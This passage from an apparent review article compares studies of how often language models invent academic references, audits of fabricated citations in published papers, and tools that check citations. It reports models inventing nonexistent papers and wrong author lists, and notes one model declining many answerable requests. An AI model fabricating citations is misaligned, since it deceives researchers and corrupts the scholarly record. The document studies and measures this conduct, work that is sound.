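GhostCite forbade models to give fewer references than requested. Topaz and colleagues did not require a fixed number of references and counted refusals separately, yet 24 of their 26 models declined fewer than 3% of requests. Lifting GhostCite's ban might therefore have changed little for most models. Explicitly inviting models to admit uncertainty, as Naboulsi did, may have more effect.

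The exceptions were both from Anthropic. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 14.9% of the requests and Claude Opus 4.8 declined 52.1%, explaining that they could not supply reliable details. Opus 4.8 had the lowest fabrication rate of all 26 models, at 10.2% of its responses including refusals, or 21.3% of the requests it answered.

Opus 4.8 probably declined many requests that it could have answered with a real paper. It named a real paper in about 38% of its responses, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, which almost always answered, named one in more than 84% and fabricated a citation in 13.0%. The answers Opus 4.8 did give were less reliable than Sonnet's, but they should have been unusually reliable if it had declined mainly the requests it would have gotten wrong. This comparison is rough because the number of responses and the passages covered varied between models.

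A model can also abstain by giving a shorter list. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini gave 3,555 references and had the lowest fabrication rate, 11.4%. DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 8,471 references for the same prompts. Although 28.9% of them were fabricated, it still gave nearly twice as many real ones (6,023 compared with 3,149).

Naser's rates for individual models may understate how often the models fabricate references when working from memory. Together, the rates imply that 41.7% of all the references were fabricated, but the rates for "recent" and "seminal" works were both higher. The study also used what Naser calls candidate-pool prompts, which would have lowered each model's overall rate if they offered real papers to choose from.

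When Naser asked the same topical questions without requesting references, none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. Naser concludes that models fabricate citations in response to the request and not because of an intrinsic tendency. That seems too strong, since a model cannot fabricate citations if it gives none, and a model asked for references could answer with either real papers or invented ones.

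### What each test counts as an error

Zhao and colleagues sorted references into existing, fabricated and unresolved, so the fabrication rate depends on how the unresolved ones are counted. Under the basic prompt, they labeled 15.7% of Claude Sonnet's references fabricated and 46.2% unresolved. When they checked 35 unresolved references from all the models by hand, 16 were fabricated. If that proportion holds for Claude Sonnet, its true rate is about 37%. Counting every reference without a firm match as fabricated would give 62%.

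Whether a test checks more than the title matters just as much. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, 42.9% of responses contained the title of a real paper, but only 14.9% of all responses also had a working identifier and the right journal, year and authors. So about two-thirds of the references that would pass a title check had another error. In the most common error, the model named the right first author but invented the coauthors.

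A fabrication rate can also be misleadingly low if the total includes references that are too vague to check. In the hypospadias study, more than half of the references from DeepSeek and ChatGPT-4o were general mentions of a guideline that couldn't be looked up. Excluding these raises DeepSeek's fabrication rate from 33% to 68% and ChatGPT-4o's from 15% to 42%.

Each row of the table shows a change to one feature of a test. The first row compares two separate studies that used different rules for a match, and each of the other rows compares results within a single study.

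| What changes | Model and test | Rate under one condition | Rate under another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Claude Haiku 4.5, Naser and *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* | References without search: 56.8% | Choice from 30 papers shown: 0.36% |
| Task | Claude Sonnet, Zhao and colleagues | Any publication year: 15.7% | Limited range of years: 34.7% |
| Search | Claude Opus 4.5, Fan and colleagues | Off: about 60% | On: about 30% |
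| Search and reasoning options, possibly without working search | GPT-5, Xu and colleagues | Off: 42.5% | On: 59.0% |
| Treatment of abstention | Claude Opus 4.8, Topaz and colleagues | Share of all responses: 10.2% | Share of requests answered: 21.3% |
| Definition of error | Claude Sonnet, Zhao and colleagues | Labeled fabricated: 15.7% | No firm match: 61.9% |
| Definition of error | ChatGPT-5, *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* | Fabricated work: 7.1% | Any mistake in the reference: 50.7% |

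The changes in definition and in the treatment of refusals are large enough to reverse a comparison between two studies, even though the models' answers stay the same. ChatGPT-5 looks far better than Claude Sonnet if one study reports fabricated works and the other reports everything without a firm match, but the advantage nearly disappears if both use the broadest definition.

### Newer models

The early medical results are now only of historical interest. Chelli and Ruetsch-Chelli (2024) tested whether chatbots could reproduce the reference lists of 11 systematic reviews on shoulder injuries. The hallucination rate was 39.6% for GPT-3.5, 28.6% for GPT-4 and 91.4% for Google's Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. A reference counted as hallucinated if any two of the title, first author and year were wrong, so a real paper cited with the wrong first author and year was a hallucination, although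 it would have passed in GhostCite.

Models have improved since, at least without search. Topaz and colleagues ran their test in April and July 2026 and included five models released that year. Those five fabricated 35.3% of their responses, compared with 55.4% for all 26 models, and got every field right in 31.8%, compared with 14.9%. Part of the advantage may come from more recent training data, and Opus 4.8's many refusals could also lower their fabrication rate.

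That second explanation does not apply to the improvement in author lists. Claude Opus 4.6 and the older Sonnet 4.5 gave verifiable references at nearly the same rate, 77.6% and 76.6%, but Opus 4.6 got the authors right in 78.7% of those references and Sonnet 4.5 in only 28.7%. GPT-5.5 gave verifiable references in 75.8% of its responses and got the authors right in 68.4% of those references. Opus 4.6, the best of the 26 models, got every field right in only 54.6% of its responses.

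Newer versions of a model do not always fabricate fewer citations. In Naser's test, the fabrication rate fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, but it rose from 48.8% with Claude Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5.

Small studies can also wrongly suggest that newer models are worse. *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management* reports that 15 of ChatGPT-5.3's 45 references (33.3%) did not match any article in PubMed, whereas ChatGPT-5 had fabricated 7% of its orthopedic references. With 45 references, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and a real work outside PubMed would also count as a failure. The two models were also asked different questions, so the results can't show that the newer version is worse.

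As of early December 2026, no published test appears to have measured how often the GPT-6, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 4 models invent academic references, with or without working search. The closest results are for GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and they cover only biomedicine. GhostCite tested even older models, so its ranking is a poor guide to which company's current model invents the fewest references.

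## Searching published papers for fabricated citations

Testing language models can show how often they invent references, but not how many of those references end up in published papers, because authors can check a suggestion or ignore it. For the second part of the GhostCite study, Xu and colleagues searched 56,381 papers published at eight conferences between 2020 and 2025. About 90% came from four AI conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, AAAI and IJCAI) and the rest from four computer security conferences (USENIX Security, CCS, NDSS and IEEE S&P).

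The papers contained 2,199,409 references, about 39 per paper. CiteVerifier searched for every title and flagged those without a close match. After the team filtered out text-extraction errors, 2,530 flagged references remained.

Sixteen research assistants spent about a month looking for these works. They checked each reference at least twice, and two researchers then reviewed the ones the assistants had classed as invalid. They confirmed 739 invalid citations, about one in every 3,000 references. Of these, 603 were untraceable ghost citations and 136 were erroneous citations of real works.

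The 739 invalid citations came from 604 papers, or 1.07% of the total. Most of these papers had only one, but 68 had at least two, and one had nine. Xu and colleagues report that 544 papers had exactly one, which must be a slip, since 604 − 68 is 536. The 68 papers therefore contained 203 invalid citations, more than a quarter of the 739.

The AI and security conferences had nearly the same share of affected papers, 1.08% and 1.01%. Individual conferences varied more, from 0.56% at IEEE S&P to 2.56% at NDSS. But the NDSS figure comes from only 18 affected papers out of 702, so the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 1.6% to 4%.

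### An invented article and a wrong title

One ghost citation, in a NeurIPS 2025 paper, credits Alex Brown and James Wilson with "Adaptive watermarking for source code protection", supposedly published in the *Journal of Software Engineering* in 2023. Xu and colleagues found no such article in Google Scholar, DBLP or the other major indexes. They see the generic names and plausible journal title as clear signs of a language model. That is a reasonable guess, though only the paper's authors could confirm it.

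The most repeated invalid citation probably has a more ordinary origin. "AugMix: A Simple Data Processing Method to Improve Robustness and Uncertainty" is a real paper from ICLR 2020, an AI conference. Sixteen papers at AAAI, IJCAI and NeurIPS cite it as "Augmix: A simple method to improve robustness and uncertainty under data shift". Google Scholar lists 220 citations under that wrong title.

The team traced the mistake to OpenReview, the website where ICLR publishes its submissions and reviews. OpenReview has a button that supplies a paper's reference, and for this paper it gives the wrong title. Xu and colleagues think all the copies may have come from there, although some authors could have taken the reference from one another's papers. In the team's survey, 72.6% of respondents said they rely on the similar button in Google Scholar, so one incorrect record can end up in many bibliographies.

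The ten most repeated invalid titles account for 48 of the 739 citations. This kind of copying doesn't require a language model, and it produces a steady background of invalid citations that anyone estimating AI's effect has to subtract.

### The rise in 2025

At these eight conferences, between 0.76% and 0.98% of papers contained an invalid citation each year from 2020 to 2024, with an average of 0.89%. The share rose to 1.61% in 2025.

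The conferences published 14,607 papers in 2025, so about 235 of them had at least one invalid citation. At the earlier rate, there would have been about 130. The excess is

14,607 × (1.61% − 0.89%) ≈ 105 papers

or about one in every 140 papers published that year. The margin of error is about 33 papers either way, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the whole rise. But even in 2025, more than half of the affected papers are no more than the earlier rate would have produced.

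A change in the mix of conferences can't explain the rise either. NeurIPS has a higher rate than the other large conferences, but it supplied 36% of the papers both in 2025 and in the five years before. If each conference's rate had stayed constant, the changing mix would have raised the overall share by only about 0.01 percentage points. Longer reference lists give each paper more chances to contain a mistake, but the lists would have had to grow by about 80% in a single year to explain the rise.

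### How many the search may have missed

The team's clean check of 400 references that CiteVerifier had passed still leaves room for some 16,000 invalid citations. If a share *p* of the passed references were invalid, the chance of drawing 400 good ones would be

(1 − *p*)^400

This falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.75%, which gives the figure of 16,000. If that many invalid citations were spread evenly, about a quarter of all the papers would contain at least one, instead of 1.07%.

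The true number is probably far lower. If CiteVerifier had done as well on the published papers as in the benchmark, it would have missed only a few.

Published references are harder to check because an invented title may already have a stub entry in Google Scholar with exactly the same wording. CiteVerifier did flag the untraceable 2018 article on hardware Trojans, which exists only as a stub, so stubs don't always make it miss an invented reference, but nobody has measured how often they do. To show that CiteVerifier missed no more invalid references than it caught, the team would have to check about 9,000 of the references it passed and find none invalid.

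### Two much larger audits

Two other teams searched about 2.5 million papers each and got very different results. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references. They are not the group that tested limits on publication years. The papers came from the preprint archives arXiv, bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences, law and humanities), and from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical journal articles.

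The researchers first looked up each title in a combined copy of two large indexes, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, which left 4.9% of the references without a match. A language model then removed websites and other nonacademic sources, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%. Finally, they searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated how many of the remaining references were fabricated without trying to decide which ones were. Some references always fail to match because of typing errors or gaps in the indexes, so the team used the failure rate from before language models were widely used as a baseline and counted only the excess. For example, if 1% of references had no match in 2022 and 1.39% had none in 2025, the estimated fabrication rate for 2025 would be 0.39%.

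That is the team's estimate for arXiv in August 2025. The rates were 0.21% for bioRxiv, 0.27% for PubMed Central and 1.91% for SSRN. The four archives gained an estimated 12,738 fabricated citations that month. Nearly two-thirds were in PubMed Central, where the team had searched a 10% sample and scaled up the result. Their data ended in August, so they estimated the total for 2025, 146,932 fabricated citations, by assuming that the trend continued to December.

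They call the estimate conservative, partly because their search allows for spelling and formatting errors. It also accepts a title if Google Scholar shows several papers citing it. The wrong AugMix title would pass this test, and so would an invented title that enough papers had cited. But anything else that made references harder to match after 2022 would inflate the estimate. New papers that the indexes had not yet added could do this.

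The other large audit is *Fabricated citations*, a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026). They searched 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central from January 2023 to February 2026, checking only references with a PubMed number, which identifies an article in PubMed. Their program retrieved that article and compared it with the reference. If the two did not match, and a language model classified the difference as more than an abbreviated title, the program searched for the cited title in four indexes. They counted a title as fabricated if it appeared in none of them.

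Topaz and colleagues used a program that flagged 4,046 references in 2,810 papers as fabricated. The share of papers with at least one flagged reference rose from about one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 by early 2026. Three reviewers checked a sample of 500 entries and put the program's precision at 91%, so roughly 3,700 of the 4,046 are probably fabricated. The sample was not designed to measure how many fabricated references the program missed.

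Ella Flemyng, head of editorial policy and research integrity at the evidence-review organization Cochrane, told the news site Retraction Watch that the letter left out considerable detail about its methods. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) also quotes Mohammad Hosseini, who called the analysis "simplistic" because it doesn't distinguish references that matter to a paper's conclusions from other references.

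Both teams searched PubMed Central, but they checked different kinds of references, and their rates there differ by a factor of about 20. Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025. Each paper had about 39 references with a PubMed number, so 0.013% of the references they checked were fabricated. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated 0.27% for August.

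The restriction to PubMed numbers probably explains much of the gap. An article that does not exist has no PubMed number of its own, so an invented reference normally falls among the 23% of references that Topaz and colleagues left out. They could catch it only if it carried another article's number. A commenter on Retraction Watch's report suggested that publishers' matching software attaches many of these wrong numbers automatically.

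The same reader described a 2025 article in *Applied Materials Today* with at least nine apparently invented references, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith". The *Lancet* audit could not have included this article because PubMed does not index the journal, so the audit's figure of one paper in 277 is better read as a minimum.

*Nature* published its own analysis in April 2026, in the feature by Naddaf and Quill. Retraction Watch quotes its finding that tens of thousands of publications from 2025 "might include invalid references generated by ...". Zhao, Wang and colleagues counted fabricated references rather than publications. If each affected paper had 1.4 of them, the average in the *Lancet* audit, their 146,932 would come from about 100,000 papers. The two estimates are therefore broadly similar, although they cover different collections.

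### Why RefChecker's figures are so much higher

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) used a program called RefChecker to search accepted papers from four conferences for fabricated citations. They report that about one in 20 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security in 2025 contained at least two likely fabricated citations.

GhostCite covers both NeurIPS and USENIX Security. One in 20 of the papers it includes from 2025 would be about 264 at NeurIPS and 22 at USENIX Security. Across all eight conferences and six years, Xu and colleagues found only 68 papers with two or more invalid citations. They confirmed 12 invalid citations at USENIX Security over the same period.

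Part of the difference comes from how the tools define a fabricated citation. RefChecker counts a reference as fabricated if the work does not exist or the author list is substantially wrong, while CiteVerifier accepts any reference with a real title. Among the 100 fabricated NeurIPS citations that Neralla and colleagues examined, about a third combined a real title with the wrong authors. At that rate, a title search would find about 66 of every 100 citations that meet RefChecker's definition.

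The effect is larger if RefChecker also flags author lists that people got wrong. *Testing Our Foundations*, an audit of computing education papers, confirmed 30 fabricated references after a manual review of 464 candidates. It set aside 225 others, mostly because they listed the wrong authors for a real title. Including them would have raised the total to 255.

The two studies also differ in whether people made the final decision. People searched for every reference CiteVerifier flagged and rejected about 70% of the flags. RefChecker sends unresolved references to a further automated web search and produces a count of "likely" fabrications. In one scan, this cost about four cents per paper, too little to pay for much human checking.

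Even a very accurate program can produce a high share of suspicious papers in this way. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.9% of real references and each paper has 39 of them. The average paper then has about 0.35 false flags. If they fall at random, the share of papers with at least two is

1 − e^(−0.35) × (1 + 0.35) ≈ 5%

This would flag one paper in 20 even if no citations were fabricated. Russinovich and colleagues report that usually less than 1% of references fail their test, so an error rate just under 1% could in principle account for the whole result. The calculation doesn't show that errors did account for it, but it shows how accurate the program has to be before the share of flagged papers is good evidence of fabrication.

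In an independent test, described in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) ran RefChecker on 104 references that they had checked by hand. It flagged 32 of the 33 problematic references, but also 36 of the 71 good ones. The audit's false-positive rate must have been far lower, or almost every paper would have failed. The test may have counted warnings about years or conference names, which Russinovich and colleagues exclude.

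How a team classifies its failed searches can change the result just as much. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) covers the same 5,514 references as İlter's audit of AI survey papers. Of these references, 939 had no match, but only 5.1% of those 939 had titles that weren't even remotely similar to any real title. Counting only this group reduces the share of bad references from 17.0% to 0.9%.

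GhostCite's estimate may also be too low. Its clean sample of 400 doesn't rule out enough missed fabrications for about 3.5% of papers to contain two or more, or a larger share if they cluster. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimate that 0.39% of references on arXiv are fabricated, more than ten times the share in GhostCite, although their estimate includes preprints that no conference accepted.

Other conference audits fall between the two. GPTZero, the detection company, scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and published 100 confirmed fabrications from at least 51 of them (about 1.1%). The company says it found hundreds, so this count is incomplete. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found at least one fabricated citation in 2.59% of 2025 papers at three computational linguistics conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, and in 3.7% of those at EMNLP alone. When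 the organizers of ACL 2026 checked the final versions of accepted papers, they found more than 100 that cited nonexistent literature.

The share of 2025 AI conference papers that cite at least one nonexistent work therefore seems more likely to be 1% to 4% than RefChecker's higher figure. RefChecker's figure may still be right for its broader definition. People could find out by checking a random sample of its flags, as the GhostCite team did with CiteVerifier's.

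The table sets out what each audit counted.

| Audit | Papers searched | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 56,381 from eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | Untraceable works and wrong details, confirmed by hand after a title search | 1.07% of papers; 1.61% in 2025 |
| Russinovich and colleagues | Accepted papers from ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security | Nonexistent works and substantially wrong author lists | About 5% of 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two likely cases |
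| GPTZero | 4,841 from NeurIPS 2025 | Confirmed fabrications that nobody had reported before | 100 citations in at least 51 papers |
| Sakai and colleagues | ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2024 and 2025 | Fabricated citations | 0.28% of papers in 2024; 2.59% in 2025 |
| *Testing Our Foundations* | Computing education papers | Verifiably fabricated details, confirmed by hand | 30 references in 14 papers |
| Zhao, Wang and colleagues | 2.5 million from four archives, January 2020 to August 2025 | Unmatched titles above the earlier baseline | An estimated 146,932 references in 2025 |
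| Topaz and colleagues | 2.5 million from PubMed Central, January 2023 to February 2026 | Titles in no index, among references with a PubMed number | 4,046 references in 2,810 papers; one paper in 277 in early 2026 |

### The evidence that AI caused the rise

Xu and colleagues write that their data alone do not establish a cause. The share of affected conference papers stayed flat in 2023 and 2024, even though OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the early chatbots readily invented references. At first sight, this is evidence against AI as the cause.

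Part of the delay comes from publishing. Authors submit conference papers months before publication, so most papers in the 2024 proceedings were written before the middle of that year. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found the steepest growth from mid-2024, as did Topaz and colleagues. A rise that started then would appear in the GhostCite conferences mainly in 2025.

This still leaves about 18 months between the release of ChatGPT and the steep growth. Zhao, Wang and colleagues suggest that the turning point came when AI products began to search the web and assemble citations for their users. Xu and colleagues point to agents, programs that can write whole sections of a paper with little supervision, and date their effect to 2025. Neither team tested its explanation. Both explanations are a little surprising, since working search should make invented references less common. But easier tools may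 have led many more authors to let a model write their bibliographies.

Fabricated citations increased at similar times in very different collections, so a quirk of one index or program is unlikely to be the cause. At the computational linguistics conferences, the number of affected papers rose from 20 in 2024 to 275 in 2025. In the computing education audit, all 30 confirmed fabrications came from 2025 and 2026. SIGCSE TS had the most, with three in 2025 and 17 in 2026.

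The papers' own wording provides more direct evidence. Zhao, Wang and colleagues estimated from abstracts how much authors in each arXiv subfield used language models. Subfields with more AI-assisted writing tended to have more fabricated citations. The correlation was a moderate 0.441, so one measure accounts for about 19% of the variation in the other. The researchers found the same association when they compared individual papers.

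Inexperience could explain some of this association. On arXiv, last authors on papers with fabricated citations had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than last authors on comparable papers, and 32.1% had published none. Inexperienced authors may use AI more and also make more citation mistakes without it. But inexperience would explain a sudden rise in fabricated citations only if new researchers' share of papers had also suddenly grown.

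The fabricated references also resemble what models produce. When their listed authors matched real people, those people had 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than people listed on comparable real references. The real references in the same papers also tended to have prominent authors. This would make sense if a model had suggested both, because models reproduce famous work best. A person who half-remembers a paper might also attach a famous name to it, but that would not explain why the real references tended to have prominent authors.

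Xu and colleagues suggest that papers with several invalid citations are more likely to involve AI, because a model can invent several in one answer. But an author who copies from a single bad bibliography can produce the same pattern. Fabricated citations are also usually spread across many papers, with only a few in each. Zhao, Wang and colleagues found that most of the growth came from papers in which no more than 10% of the references had no match, and 91% of the affected papers in the *Lancet* audit had only one or two fabricated references. Authors who mix a few unchecked suggestions into an otherwise genuine list would produce this result.

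CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz and colleagues mention two other possible contributors, a change in which journals PubMed Central indexes and greater activity by paper mills, which are businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts. In one surgical journal, the same two people were the core coauthors of 11 papers from 2025 with 15 fabricated references on subjects as different as gene editing and gut bacteria. Paper mills can use language models too, so the paper mill and AI explanations can overlap.

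AI is the most likely cause of most of the rise, but the evidence does not show where any single reference came from. The most direct test would be to ask the researchers who wrote the affected papers, including some from before 2023 for comparison, how the references got there. Even if AI caused the entire increase at the GhostCite conferences, it would account for about 105 of the 604 affected papers, or 17%.

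## Using language models and other tools to check citations

Checking thousands of references by hand is slow, so Xu and colleagues ran a side experiment to see whether language models could pick out the fabricated ones. They took 50 valid and 50 invalid references from their study of published papers and gave them, one at a time, to each of the 13 models, with search and reasoning turned on. On average, the models judged only 38% of them correctly, compared with about 50% for a coin toss.

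| Model | Valid entries accepted (of 50) | Invalid entries flagged (of 50) | Correct answers (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE | 6 | 50 | 56 |
| Hunyuan | 19 | 29 | 48 |
| Seed | 31 | 16 | 47 |
| Phi-4 | 12 | 29 | 41 |
| Kimi | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| GPT-5 | 8 | 28 | 36 |
| Llama 4 | 19 | 16 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | 16 | 19 | 35 |
| Qwen-3 | 13 | 21 | 34 |
| GLM-4.5 | 19 | 14 | 33 |
| Gemini | 20 | 12 | 32 |
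| Grok 4 | 14 | 18 | 32 |
| Claude 4 | 12 | 15 | 27 |

Only ERNIE scored above 50%, and it did so by flagging almost every entry, including 44 of the 50 valid ones. Xu and colleagues report its "precision" as 100% because it flagged all 50 invalid entries. Precision normally means the share of flags that are correct, which for ERNIE was 50 out of 94, or 53%.

### Why the models did worse than a coin

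Half of the 100 entries were valid, so a model that knew nothing about the references could score 50% by accepting or rejecting all of them. Random guessing would also average 50%, and would usually score between 40% and 60%. Eight of the 13 models scored below 40%, including Claude Sonnet 4, which was wrong about 73% of the entries.

On average, the models rejected 69% of the valid entries and 45% of the invalid ones, so their answers were related to validity, but in the wrong direction. The four small models, which had some of the highest fabrication rates in the benchmark, had the four highest scores on this test. They averaged 48%, about what guessing would give, while the other nine averaged 34%. Ignorance of the literature can't explain why the better-informed models did worse, so the cause is more likely to be the entries or the scoring.

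Some of the invalid entries may be near-copies of titles that are common in the models' training data, such as the wrong title for the AugMix paper. So many papers repeat that wrong title that a search could appear to confirm it. GhostCite's figures allow a rough test of this explanation. Of the 739 invalid citations that the reviewers confirmed, 136 were erroneous citations of real works, so a random draw of 50 would include about nine. Even if the models accepted nearly all nine, they would have flagged only about 55% of the other 41, compared with 69% of the valid entries. Near-copies of real papers probably contributed to the result, but they can't explain all of it.

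The prompt also didn't match the labels very well. It asked whether the title, authors, year and venue were accurate in combination, while CiteVerifier judges a reference by its title. A reference to a real paper with a slightly wrong year could be valid by its title but false under the prompt. This would explain why models rejected valid entries, but not why they accepted more than half of the invalid ones. The team could count how often a model objected to the year or the authors, because the prompt asked for a short reason with each answer, but the published results give only each model's totals.

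Another possibility is that the valid entries were unusually hard to verify. The team's reviewers had confirmed two groups of valid references in the published papers, 400 that CiteVerifier had passed and 1,301 that it had wrongly flagged. Xu and colleagues do not say which group supplied the 50 entries. If they came from the flagged group, no automatic search could match their titles, and a model could reasonably mark them as invalid. Testing this would require the list of entries.

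These explanations could all be partly true. A scoring mistake that swapped "valid" and "invalid" would also produce the pattern. There is no direct evidence of such a mistake, but correcting it would make the average 62% and put Claude first and ERNIE last, a ranking much more like the one for writing references. Xu and colleagues conclude that models cannot reliably verify citations. That is a sensible warning for anyone who might trust a chatbot's verdict, but this test is poor evidence of how well the models can judge citations.

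### Clean references and messy ones

*CiteAudit* (Shi, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a much larger test, gave very different results depending on where the references came from. The controlled part contains 3,586 real references from bibliographic databases and 2,500 fakes made by changing the title, authors or other details of real ones. The other part contains references from actual manuscripts, 2,889 of them correct and 467 fabricated or seriously wrong. The test's "fake" category therefore includes many erroneous citations.

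| Checker | Controlled test: fakes caught | Controlled test: real references flagged | Manuscripts: fakes caught | Manuscripts: real references flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 91% | 0% | 78% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99% | 94% | 75% | 26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | 14% | 75% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 72% | 18% | 72% | 47% |
| CiteAudit | 100% | 5% | 100% | 3% |

In the controlled test, GPT-5.2 caught 2,284 fake references and flagged no real ones. On references from manuscripts, it wrongly flagged 1,380 real ones, and only 21% of its flags were correct. Database records are complete and tidy, whereas authors abbreviate names and leave out details, which may have made real references look suspicious. Shi and colleagues also tried the models' web versions, which did not reliably search even when told to.

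Claude Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, flagged almost every real reference in the controlled test but only about a quarter of those from manuscripts. The team praises Claude's recognition of real references in the controlled test, but this contradicts the team's own table, so either the description or the table must be wrong.

Shi and colleagues argue that their artificial fakes resemble natural ones because GPTZero caught 72% of both. That comparison leaves out real citations, which three of the checkers in the table wrongly flagged at very different rates in the two tests. The manuscript results also match the controlled test oddly closely. The number of fakes GPTZero caught, the number Gemini caught, and the number of real citations Gemini wrongly flagged are each the nearest whole number to what that tool's rate in the controlled test would predict. Three such matches would rarely occur by chance,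 so the manuscript results need repeating before anyone relies on them.

CiteAudit is also the name of the team's own checker, which divides the work among several "agents", or programs with separate tasks, most of them built on Alibaba's Qwen3-VL-235B model. They work in this order:

1. An extractor reads the PDF and splits each reference into its title, authors and other fields.
2. A memory agent looks for the reference among those the system has already verified.
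3. If it isn't there, a search agent runs a Google search and retrieves the full content of the top five results.
4. A judge compares the reference with those results.
5. If the judge finds no match, a scholar agent searches Google Scholar and similar sources, and the judge decides again.

A planning agent moves each reference from one step to the next and stops as soon as a step confirms it. The judge must use only the retrieved results, not its own memory. It requires every word of an academic title to match but allows initials, shortened author lists and a difference of up to two years between a preprint and its published version. It must also reject a match if the only evidence is another paper's bibliography, which should stop it from accepting an invented reference that other authors have copied.

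CiteAudit caught every fake citation in both tests. However, its developers included an artificial fake in the benchmark only if their own searches found no matching record, so the benchmark excludes some of the cases most likely to fool a system that searches the same way. The reported cost of zero leaves out the expensive hardware the model ran on.

### Newer models and commercial checkers

More recent models did better when they received clean references. Li, Lin and Ma (2026), in *Source or It Didn't Happen*, tested three chatbots and several checkers on 2,450 references, most of them altered versions of real ones. Of the 1,156 with a definite error in one field, GPT-5.5 caught 97%, Claude Opus 4.7 caught 87% and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 46%. The three chatbots wrongly flagged between 2% and 6% of the 1,023 correct references as hallucinated. GPT-5.5's catch rate fell to 90% when it had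 to read the references from a PDF.

A pilot study from October 2026 had similar results but is too small to be strong evidence. Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, mixed ten nonexistent references into a set of 100 from student dissertations and told two chatbots to look up every entry. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten. Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged all but one, whose title closely resembled that of a real publication. With only ten fabrications, a checker that catches three-quarters of them on average would catch all ten about once in 18 attempts. Ali and Elawady do not report how many real references the chatbots flagged, so it is unclear whether the method would save an examiner time.

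A company's accuracy figure can be just as hard to interpret. According to Fortune (2026), GPTZero says its citation checker is more than 99% accurate. In the test by Li and colleagues, it caught 67% of the faulty references and flagged 37% of the correct ones. Its results on the manuscripts in *CiteAudit* were similar. Both groups were promoting a competing checker, and both counted errors such as wrong years as well as invented works. But GPTZero caught only 51% of the wrong titles in the test by Li and colleagues, so the broader definition of an error doesn't fully explain the gap between the company's figure and these results.

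### Five dedicated checkers compared

Badalova and Mayr, who work at a German social science institute, ran RefChecker and four other free checkers on their 104 hand-checked references. The references came from three documents, and their errors included wrong titles, authors and venues, and DOIs that led nowhere.

| Checker | Where it looks | Good references flagged (of 71) | Problematic references missed (of 33) | Share of flags that were right |
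|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Five indexes, then a web search with a language model | 36 | 1 | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 34 | 2 | 48% |
| Hallucinator | About ten indexes | 28 | 4 | 51% |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP and OpenAlex | 53 | 9 | 31% |
| HalluCiteChecker | Local copies of DBLP, arXiv and the ACL Anthology | 20 | 15 | 47% |

Hallucinator had the best balance, but half of its flags were wrong. HalRef did no better than chance, flagging 73% of the problematic references and 75% of the good ones. Its developer designed it for papers in the format used by computational linguistics conferences, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

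The comparison is too small to rank the other four with confidence. One document supplied 26 of the 33 problematic references, so a checker that handled that document's format badly would have done poorly overall. Badalova and Mayr blame many of the errors on faulty extraction from PDFs and gaps in the indexes. Their comparison is still useful evidence because none of the checkers was their own. Neralla and colleagues note that CheckIfExist's developer presented it without measuring its performance on a separate set of fabrications. Their own checker missed six of 100 known fabrications, but the test included no real references, so it couldn't show whether the checker wrongly flags them.

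A checker's score also depends on whether the test contains the kinds of errors it checks for. HalluCiteChecker missed more problematic references than any other tool, but it compares only titles, as CiteVerifier does. Hallucinator caught 29 of the 33 references here (88%), but only 24% in Li and colleagues' test. It checks titles and authors, and only 398 of the 1,156 faulty references in that test had an error in either, so even a perfect check of both would have caught just 34%.

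### Looking up an index, asking a model or doing both

Looking up citations in an index takes little computing power, and a matching record gives an editor something to inspect. It can also keep manuscripts confidential. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) avoided generative AI and outside services in *HalluCiteChecker* because some conferences restrict their use in peer review. Their checker runs offline on an ordinary laptop and takes only seconds. When it finds no record, however, the cause may be a gap in the index or a badly extracted title rather than an invented citation.

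A language model can recognize that two differently written references describe the same paper. But if it checks citations from memory, it is unreliable for obscure work, which models recall poorly. If it searches, the user has to confirm that it did and needs a link to the publication, even if the model's explanation sounds confident.

Combining the two makes the task easier, because the model only has to compare the reference with a record it is given. *CiteCheck* (2026) describes another checker with this design. Shi and colleagues tested what parts of their system contribute by removing them and rerunning the system on the references from manuscripts. When they replaced the model acting as judge with exact text matching, the system still caught every fake, but the share of its flags that were right fell from 86% to 23%. When they kept the model but removed the search of scholarly sources,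 the system caught only 68% of the fakes.

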